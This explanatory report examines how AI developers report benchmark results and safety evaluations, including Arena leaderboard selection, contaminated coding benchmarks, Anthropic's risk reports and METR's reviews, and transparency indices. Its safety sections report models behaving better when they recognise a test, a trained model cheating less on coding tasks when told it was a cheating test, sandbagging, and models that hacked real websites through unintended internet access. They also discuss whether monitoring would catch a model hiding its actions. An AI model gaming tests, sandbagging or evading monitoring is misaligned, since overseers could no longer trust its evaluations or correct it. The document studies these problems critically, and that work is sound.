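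Real versions also differ in quality. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise is again 11. The combined spread is √(20² + 11²), or about 23, so the best of 27 would score about 46 points above the average version. Around 35 of those points would reflect real quality and 11 would be luck. New votes remove the luck, as Arena argued, and helping a company find its best version is a legitimate use of the site. But the launch announcement usually quotes the score on launch day, before those votes arrive.

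Private testing also gives developers more data. When Singh and colleagues went from one test version to three, the share of the site's prompts that they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts. The model won 23.5% of comparisons when trained with no Arena data and 49.9% when trained with 70% Arena data. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but training on the site's own prompts probably gives some advantage there.

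Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time. Arena did neither, but promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under its current rules, which Arena (2026) set out in April, any model that a company tested anonymously before release has a preliminary score until enough new votes come in. This corrects for most of the luck in a score that was picked as the best of several. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that it had stopped showing 205 models but listed only 47 as retired. Companies may still test as many private versions as capacity allows and withdraw them, and nobody has to publish the number, so readers can't see how much selection went into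 a score.

### Scoring a version that customers cannot get

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, and it immediately ranked second on the Arena leaderboard. The programmer Simon Willison first reported the ranking without qualification. He then added a correction in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, noting that Meta had attributed the score of 1,417 to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model that people could download.

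The site's operators published more than 2,000 of the contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted, the operators said Meta's reading of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to please human voters. They added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

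Meta had a partial defence. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledged that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". Meta said that it experiments with many versions. But it used the score to promote Maverick's value for money, and customers who downloaded Maverick got a different version from the one that earned the score.

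Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to *'Results Were Fudged'*, Slashdot's summary of the January 2026 interview, he said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun was leaving to start a company and openly criticized Meta's management, so he was not a neutral source, but his account fits what the operators had found. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of benchmarks as instruments of corporate power, treats the case as a warning sign but concedes that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard to prove.

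Under Arena's current rules, Meta could list the experimental model only if it made the model publicly available. A company that gives Arena's users early access to a model must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the score if the two differ.

When a developer sells one model with different safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos and Fable, the versions can score differently. R&D World (2026) compiled June scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Fable 5 scored lower because the weaker Opus 4.8 takes over a task when a safety filter stops Fable 5. Anthropic reported both scores, so buyers could see which applied to them.

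Outside testers have to decide how to count these handovers. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the newer model 85.02% on the same test, or 79.03% if tasks completed with another model's help count as failures. The higher score is more useful to a customer who will get that help anyway, but the lower one is better for comparing the models themselves. On another test, ProgramBench, Fable 5 handed over every task, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* from the education company DeepLearning.AI, so outsiders with only public access could not check how well Fable 5 itself does there.

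### Giving one model better settings

The set-up of a test can greatly change a model's score, as OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a model must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with the foundation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% for $19,000 with an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

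OpenAI put the new model's 99.9% score in the opening paragraph of its announcement. Its table compared that score with 30.2% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the software company Vellum. The Next Web (2026) repeated the comparison with 7.8%. But a Hacker News commenter quoted a note in which OpenAI estimated that Sol would score about 30% with the newer software set-up. On that estimate, the new model accounts for about 70 points of the 92-point jump, and the change of software for the other 22. The commenter argued that the Opus 5 score would need a similar correction.

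OpenAI can reasonably reply that its customers can use the adapter, so 99.9% describes what they will get, and that Astra had the highest score under both set-ups. That justifies reporting the 99.9%, but it doesn't justify the table, because a reader would take the whole gap for an improvement in the model. ARC Prize gives readers what they need by publishing both scores with their costs.

Tables that combine several companies' results often mix scores from different test setups. In R&D World's compilation, the Terminal-Bench score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comes from a run with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding software. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards and found that even when two developers report the same benchmark, the reasoning effort, selection of tasks or scaffold may differ too much for a direct comparison.

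Independent repeats could reveal the effect of these differences, but they are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks in their collection had results from only one party. Where several organisations had tested the same model on the same benchmark, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Such a gap is larger than many of the leads that companies advertise, though it doesn't show that any of the scores is wrong.

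Some developers' figures are consistent with results published elsewhere. Anthropic's September table gave Opus 5 a score of 29.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science, and the benchmark's public leaderboard had it at 30.0% with a different set-up, as Vellum noted. Anthropic also printed the standard errors, which were several times larger than the one-point difference.

### Contaminated, revised and abandoned benchmarks

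SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI released in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. A model receives a description of a fault and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. Developers regularly reported scores on it when they launched models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its scores and urged other developers to do the same.

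OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and judged 59.4% of them materially flawed. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example because the code didn't use a function name that wasn't in the problem description. Second, the problems come from public code that developers use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question a model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns about each problem, and all three models reproduced details of some problems or their solutions word for word. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one of them the model's reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software.

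The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. It comes to 82 flawed problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark, and OpenAI didn't check the rest for tests that were too lenient. Removing the 82 could still change scores a lot. If a model that scored 80.9%, the record at the time, had failed all of them, its score would have risen to about 97% with no improvement in the model. A company that reports scores on a revised version or subset of a benchmark therefore has to say so and, ideally, retest its older models. OpenAI did this for the revised FrontierMath Tier 4, reporting 97.6% for Astra and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

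SLR-Eval reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97% by September 2026. If the 500 problems were unchanged, the top-scoring model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible. Better models may be better at guessing what a hidden test requires, but some have probably seen the answers in training. Readers can't tell these explanations apart from the score alone. Only the developer can search its training data for the answers, so a developer that publishes a contaminated score without describing such a search has failed in its reporting as well as its testing.

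OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but it had similar problems. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. This time the reviewers also looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass, and found them in 9.4% of the tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that 15–24% of the benchmark's cases were unsolvable.

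There is good evidence that OpenAI's reasons for dropping the test were real, although a company trying to escape an unflattering comparison could give the same ones. OpenAI published examples that others could check, included evidence against its own model, and later admitted that its chosen replacement was also flawed. Readers have no such evidence when a developer leaves a benchmark out of its next table without saying so.

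### Disclosures that would separate honest choices from flattering ones

Companies can reasonably leave benchmarks out of a short launch table for lack of space, but a system card has room to list every benchmark the company ran. Such a list would take a page or two, and the system cards that Campsie and colleagues collected average about 30,700 words. This section's table pairs each practice with its most plausible innocent explanation and with a disclosure that would help readers judge it.

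| What the developer does | Innocent explanation | Useful disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Reports some benchmarks and omits others | Some tests are too easy, faulty or irrelevant | Every benchmark it ran on the released model, with reasons for omissions |
| Publishes the best of many versions | It has to choose one to release | The number of versions tested and a new score for the winner |
| Gives its own model better settings | Its product includes those tools | Scores under common and preferred settings, with costs |
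| Changes the version or subset of a benchmark | The change removes errors | The previous model's score on the new version |
| Scores a version it doesn't release | Models change until launch | Confirmation that the two are identical, or both scores |
| Reports a score that contamination may have raised | Public questions spread widely | The result of a search for test items in the training data, and a held-out score |
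| Drops a benchmark | The test no longer separates good models | The evidence against it and one last score |

All of these disclosures depend on the developer's honesty about what it ran. Naming the tests in advance would give outsiders something to check. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a version of this for researchers who use language models as tools, for example to label data. These researchers could otherwise try different set-ups until they get the answer they want. Under the proposal, they would use current models to choose a procedure, commit to it, and run the final analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. A developer could similarly publish the benchmarks, settings and number of attempts for its next model before training ends.

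The paper notes a loophole in its proposal, which is that a researcher could privately register many procedures and reveal only the one that worked. This is a practical risk, because four of the six models released after the paper's own registration still gave a misleading result under at least one of the set-ups. Developers could close the loophole by publishing a single dated list of registered procedures for each model, so that readers would notice a missing result as easily as a bad one.

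If a developer publishes its list of benchmarks in advance, its own staff also know what to train for, so the questions would have to be kept out of training. Developers also need a way to withdraw a test that turns out to be broken. OpenAI in effect named SWE-Bench Pro in advance when it recommended the benchmark in February. Holding the company to that choice after its audit would have forced it to keep publishing a score it no longer believed. It could have kept to its choice and still disclosed the benchmark's problems by publishing the score with the audit.

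## Do developers state the limits of their evidence, and do their safety conclusions follow from it?

Release documents contain limitations of the model and limitations of the evidence. Model limitations are things the model does badly, such as Mythos 5.1's weaker honesty under pressure. Disclosing them mainly helps people decide how to use the model. Evidence limitations are things the tests cannot show, and they affect how far readers can trust the safety conclusion. For example, OpenAI admitted a fault in a test when it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

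A long list of a model's weaknesses can look like candour while also supporting the company's decision to release the model. Admitting that the tests might have missed something makes that decision harder to defend. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed the failings of its model Opus 4.6, including that it could not manage ambiguous tasks lasting a week. These failings were part of the company's reason for rating the risk from automated research "very low".

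### What the tests could not show

Weak elicitation is one such limit. In its card for o1, OpenAI warned that its dangerous-capability results were a lower bound on the risk, because better prompts, extra training, more scaffolding or longer runs might bring out more ability. It also tested a near-final version of the model and said the released one might perform differently. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and praised both caveats for keeping OpenAI's claims in line with its measurements.

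But a lower bound can't support a claim of safety on its own, because it shows only that a model is at least as dangerous as the tests found. A company that releases a model because it fell below a threshold needs to show that the model is no more dangerous than the tests found, so it has to argue that its testers tried about as hard as a real attacker would.

A second limit is saturation, when models score so high on a test that it can no longer separate a safe model from a dangerous one. For the February report, Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on two private sets of AI research tasks. The model reached or came close to the ceiling on most of the first set and scored 0.613 on the second. A score below 0.6 would have led Anthropic to rule out that the model had the ability of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic published both results and conceded that its claim was getting harder to demonstrate with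 concrete tests. In August it assessed an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, with less confidence than in earlier reports. Its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to the passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Developers also reuse results from older models. The February report's biology table has a column for Opus 4.6, but its most realistic test used Opus 4. In that test, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, and those who also had the model without its safeguards scored 63%, give or take 13 points. The second score is 2.53 times the first, below the threshold of 2.8. If the 13 points are a margin of error, the true ratio could be from about 2.0 to 3.0, so the trial doesn't show whether even Opus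 4 was below the threshold.

Anthropic labelled the result as belonging to Opus 4 and explained that it had not repeated the trial with Opus 4.6 because a new result would not have changed that model's safeguards. It already applied the stronger safeguards to every model at least as capable as Opus 4. This is a reasonable way to save money on an expensive test, but it means the table contains no direct measure of how much more Opus 4.6 would help an attacker.

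Lack of time is a weaker excuse for incomplete testing. *Parv Mahajan's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, criticises Anthropic's biology assessment of Opus 5. The model matched or beat Mythos 5 on nearly every automated benchmark, and Anthropic ran out of time for studies with human participants. Anthropic still judged Opus 5 probably less dangerous than Mythos 5, partly because it was weaker in general and partly because an early version had done worse on one long biological task. That version may have lacked abilities that later training added. Mahajan agrees with the conclusion but calls the reasoning "deeply flawed".

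Outside testers face short deadlines too. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 and called its assessment preliminary. It ran a few tests itself but relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. A short deadline is more likely to lead testers to miss an ability than to report one the model lacks.

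### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. Developers now disclose this limit, but they disagree with their critics about how much it matters.

Suppose experts think there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that a set of tests would expose the tendency 90% of the time if the model took the tests for real use. By Bayes' rule, a clean result lowers the chance to

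(0.05 × 0.1)/(0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) = 0.5%

If a model with the tendency instead recognises the tests 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, the tests expose it only 18% of the time. A clean result, which was strong evidence before, is now almost no evidence, because it lowers the chance that the model has the tendency only from 5% to 4.1%.

The 80% in this example applies to a model with something to hide. A developer can count how often its actual model remarks that it seems to be in a test, but if that model is harmless, the count doesn't show how often a dangerous one would recognize a test. Anthropic's August 2026 report argued that awareness of being tested only partly undermines its alignment tests. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it undermines them much more if the model really is dangerous.

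An experiment in the same report supports him. Anthropic took an early version of Opus 4.8 and trained it to pursue high marks by any means. The altered model cheated more than before on a set of coding tasks called ImpossibleCode, but it cheated significantly less when the researchers told it that the tasks were a test for cheating. Telling the model this made no significant difference before the extra training. The effect may differ in size when a model has to work out the purpose of a test for itself.

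METR raised the same problem when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment results, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

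A model that is aware it is being tested could also deliberately do badly on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic argued in 2025 that sandbagging on general tests would rarely help a misaligned model, since people give weak models less to do. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) disagreed, arguing that a model might have reason to hide its abilities, or mislead researchers about the trend in capabilities, while it waited for a better opportunity.

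### The staff survey of February 2026

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff to assess whether Opus 4.6 could automate research, because most of its tests were saturated. It asked the staff whether modest improvements to the model's tools could, within three months, enable it to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

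METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Its most damaging objection is that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have recorded unanimous agreement that the model fell short, even though a 40% chance of automating a junior researcher's job within three months is not a very low risk by ordinary standards.

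METR also doubted that staff could answer such a question well. Its own randomised trials had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work, and it especially doubted that they could judge the most a model could do after using it only briefly. Answers to another question in the survey also give reason for doubt, as estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

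METR rated its other objections to the survey's design as minor, but they mostly point in the same direction:

- Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff that it was a main input for ruling the ASL-4 risk level in or out.
- The key question sat in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which may have encouraged staff to understate the model.
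- Five of the 16 at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five, and not the others, to clarify what they meant. METR saw no sign of strong pressure but had only summaries of the conversations.
- Sixteen people are few. Even if 15 randomly chosen employees all say no, as many as 18% of all employees could still say yes, since 0.82¹⁵ is about 5%.

The published result was also wrong, because one of the five never directly answered the question and Anthropic counted that as a no. METR rated this a significant issue in its original review, but dropped the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. Anthropic could accurately have reported that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and that one did not answer.

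Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic reasoned that if the model could not fully automate AI research, the risk was low. METR replied that a model could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction, and that this might speed up progress enormously. Anthropic had also used AI research as a proxy for research in other fields without arguing that AI research would become dangerous first. METR thought that assumption was probably right, but it considered the overall step from "cannot fully automate" to "low risk" uncertain.

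METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field of research. METR said that if it had only had the report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. But a company has no record of public use when it decides whether to release a model, and it won't get one for a model it has no plans to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

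### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August the question had moved from whether AI could replace researchers to how much it was speeding them up. Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold that is met when the pace of progress doubles and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic treats the threshold as an early warning rather than a sign that the danger has arrived, but it has attached plans to it, including comprehensive logging of its critical AI development work.

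In its public report, which covers the period up to 15 July 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in that version was just under two, and Anthropic thought it was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

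METR used the private figures to calculate that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

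The public sentence accurately summarized Anthropic's best estimate. But "less than 2" could mean 1.2 or 1.97, which have very different implications for a company with a threshold at 2. Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for a related trend. Anthropic had acknowledged in private that it might be over the threshold, but the public wording gave readers no reason to suspect this.

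Anthropic said publicly in August that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, and that AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, wrote in response to METR's work in November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Five days after METR published, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had already argued from METR's October findings that the company had met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

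### Clear evidence, contested reasoning

METR has been more positive about the information in Anthropic's sabotage reports. It found the evidence in the 2025 pilot report generally clear and reasonably complete, with few places where a little more information could have significantly changed its opinion. Its list of objections shrank from 23 to 12 over successive drafts, partly because Anthropic revised the text. METR also found the evidence in the Opus 4.6 report generally clear, with some places where more analysis would have helped. However, it objected to some of the reasoning in both reports.

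The misalignment section of the August report has a more elaborate argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed it for METR using only the internal report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote in summary that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. His own long review of the full report shows where the argument is weakest.

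Anthropic divides misalignment into three types: the known kind, an unknown kind that would appear almost everywhere, and an unknown kind that would appear only in certain contexts. For each type i, it considers the probability pᵢ that the misalignment exists, the expected harm hᵢ if it does, and the fraction uᵢ of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The total risk is

R = p₁h₁u₁ + p₂h₂u₂ + p₃h₃u₃

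Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can fill in the values. Multiplying small probabilities together also understates the risk when safeguards can fail for the same reason. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and they fail independently, both fail 1% of the time. But if both depend on the model being unable to hide what it is doing, and there is a 5% chance that it can, both fail about 5% of the time, even though each one still fails only 10% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged this kind of dependence when it said that many of its claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities.

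Mowshowitz finds several of the other claims weakly supported. The argument that context-dependent misalignment would cause little harm rests mostly on Anthropic's past experience. Another argument relies on the assumption that it is enough to consider eight specific ways a model could cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz objects that a company prepared for those eight could still be unprepared for one it hasn't thought of.

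He also questions whether Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. During one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet on 141,006 occasions and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only later, in a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. Because Anthropic missed this at the time, readers have good reason to doubt that its monitoring would catch a model that was trying to hide.

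Even so, Mowshowitz considers the report moderately good news, because Anthropic disclosed a lot of alarming material that it could have kept to itself. He agrees that a near-term catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk "low", while he is inclined to call it "medium". The disagreement is hard to settle because neither rating has a strict definition.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

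METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents used within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it gives METR's own assessment of the risk and does not grade the companies' published arguments. Anthropic's reports are unusually easy to criticize because they set out their claims one by one, so the amount of criticism is not evidence that Anthropic reasons worse than its rivals.

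Samadi examines whether an outsider can follow each of the four companies' path from a measurement to a threshold, then to a safeguard and a decision to release. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o made the final rating easy to follow. OpenAI rated the model's overall risk "medium" because its highest-rated risk category, persuasion, was medium. But a reader may remember the rating and forget the tasks, sampling and elicitation behind it. The earlier GPT-4 card had no scorecard of risk ratings, but in it OpenAI said that some of its safeguards were "limited and brittle" and that the card's examples did not show the full range of possible harms.

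Google DeepMind's short card for Gemini 3 Pro states that the model reached none of the company's Critical Capability Levels, its thresholds for severe risk. The definitions of these levels and the reasons for the conclusion appear only in the separate safety report. A supplement on methods discloses that some scores for rival models came from those models' developers, which affects the comparison between models but not the conclusion about the safety thresholds.

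Meta's report on its model Muse Spark separates the model's abilities from the risk of the finished product. Meta judged that the model had probably reached its high-risk category in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release in its Meta AI assistant. Samadi values this separation, but it makes the safety conclusion depend mostly on the safeguards, so readers need to know how Meta tested them, how well they hold up against determined attackers and what Meta will monitor after release. The report is so thorough that readers may trust it before they read about its limits, such as the models' awareness of being tested.

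Samadi worked from published documents, while METR saw private evidence and questioned Anthropic's staff. Samadi can therefore show where a public argument has a gap, but not whether a company has unpublished evidence that would fill it.

### A limitation that readers can use

The February report contains both a vague limitation and a much better one. The vague one is in the biology chapter, where Anthropic said it was hard to tell from test scores how much the model would really help an attacker, because it did not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about the importance of hands-on knowledge, and its tests were only proxies for the dangerous tasks. These points are true, but they don't tell readers whether the real danger is likely to be higher or lower than the scores suggest.

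A few pages later, Anthropic said it had designed its defences on the assumption that an amateur would need the model's help across dozens of queries over weeks or months. It was not confident about whether someone could instead get a usable plan in one session. If so, its safeguards would still help, but it would be less confident in how much they reduced the risk. Readers can tell what is unknown and in which direction an error would affect the conclusion, but not what evidence would change Anthropic's mind. An example could be a trial in which people with a single session planned nearly as well as people with unlimited access.

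Some disclosures connect uncertainty to a decision. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it had applied the stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In August it reported results from CoBench, a test of how many of the company's past technical problems a model can diagnose. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic put the level for a model that could fully replace its research staff at 85%. METR had asked for a similar disclosure in 2025, recommending that Anthropic say which evidence was critical to its conclusion.

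The staff survey could have met the same standard if Anthropic had followed METR's advice to collect percentages, survey more people and describe how long they had used the model. Anthropic might then have stated the survey's limits like this (the numbers are invented): "Forty researchers used the model for an average of six days and gave a median probability of 4% that it could replace a junior colleague within three months. Their answers are probably too low, because they used the model only briefly and were told the survey's purpose. We do not know what the model could do with better tools. If the median reaches 10%, or if the model completes any of five week-long projects without help, we will treat it as having crossed the threshold."

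## How much do developers disclose in practice?

Many developers publish much less about their tests than Anthropic does. Researchers have tried to measure the difference by scoring companies, grading individual reports and checking large collections of published results for missing information.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known scorecard covers companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 concern its use after release. A company earns one point for each indicator if it discloses the information, whatever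 the information shows.

The team asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models. Seven did, and the team compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by an average of 9.7 points.

The final scores ranged from 14 to 95, with an average of 40.69. The table shows the totals and the 14 indicators most relevant to evaluation.

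| Company and model | Total (of 100) | Capabilities (of 4) | Risks (of 5) | Safeguards (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
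| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The paper elsewhere gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the scores in the table produce its published average.

Twelve of the 13 companies tested their model's capabilities before release and published the results with it. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) did the same for risks. Wan and colleagues suggest that one reason for the difference is that good capability scores help to sell a model, while a published risk could strengthen a lawsuit against the company.

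Most of the 13 companies gave outsiders few ways to check their results. Two released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. Five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks, and three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. None disclosed enough about the overlap between training data and test questions for readers to judge contamination.

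The 2025 edition doesn't score limitations separately, because the team merged that category into risks. Its scores therefore can't show whether companies are more candid about their models' weaknesses than about the weaknesses of their tests.

A company's total score is a poor guide to how well it reports evaluations. On the 14 indicators in the table, Writer ranks sixth despite coming second overall, while OpenAI ties with Anthropic for third despite coming seventh overall. Much of IBM's overall lead comes from earning all 34 indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, of which OpenAI earned at most three.

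A point also doesn't reflect the quality of the evidence. Wan and colleagues quote a passage from IBM as a good example of direct disclosure. It lists seven risk scores between 0.81 and 0.87, for harms such as deception and violence, but gives no margin of error. The scores are for Granite 3.0, although the Index assessed IBM on Granite 3.3.

### Did transparency fall by 17 points?

The average score on Stanford CRFM's transparency index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Most of the 17-point fall from 2024 to 2025 reported in the project's own summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), comes from a change in which companies the team scored.

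Nine companies were in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell by only six points, from 55 to 49. The four companies added in 2025 averaged about 22, while the five that dropped out after 2024 had averaged about 63. Some of the nine companies' scores changed much more than their average did. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14.

The indicators also changed, and some of the six-point fall reflects stricter requirements. Nine of the 100 indicators were unchanged, 55 were new, and the team made several of the others stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

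The rise in 2024 is just as hard to interpret. The team searched for public information itself in 2023, but in 2024 it asked companies to write reports, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The earlier searches had probably missed some material too. In 2025 the team also tried an AI agent, and for an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the human researchers had overlooked.

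The six companies in all three editions averaged 36, then 54, then 43. This suggests they disclosed somewhat more in 2025 than in 2023, but the evidence is weak because the editions' questions and methods differed so much.

The evidence of decline is better for particular disclosures. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%.

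The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Wan and colleagues published the same paper in a journal in 2026, so a citation with that date does not refer to a new round of scores.

### Three detailed reports, graded against STREAM

A company-wide score doesn't show how well the company described a particular test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) used the STREAM criteria to grade how three reports described their chemical and biological benchmarks. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

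These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little to grade. The three companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so the grades show what they chose to report without a checklist. All three graders had helped write the standard. They compared their separate judgements, resolved disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment, but only one grader did the initial grading of the Gemini report.

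OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best-described test in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23, and the best-described test in Google's met 5 of 19. When the graders combined the three companies' best reporting on each criterion, the result at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met 8, so the companies could have improved a good deal by adopting each other's reporting practices.

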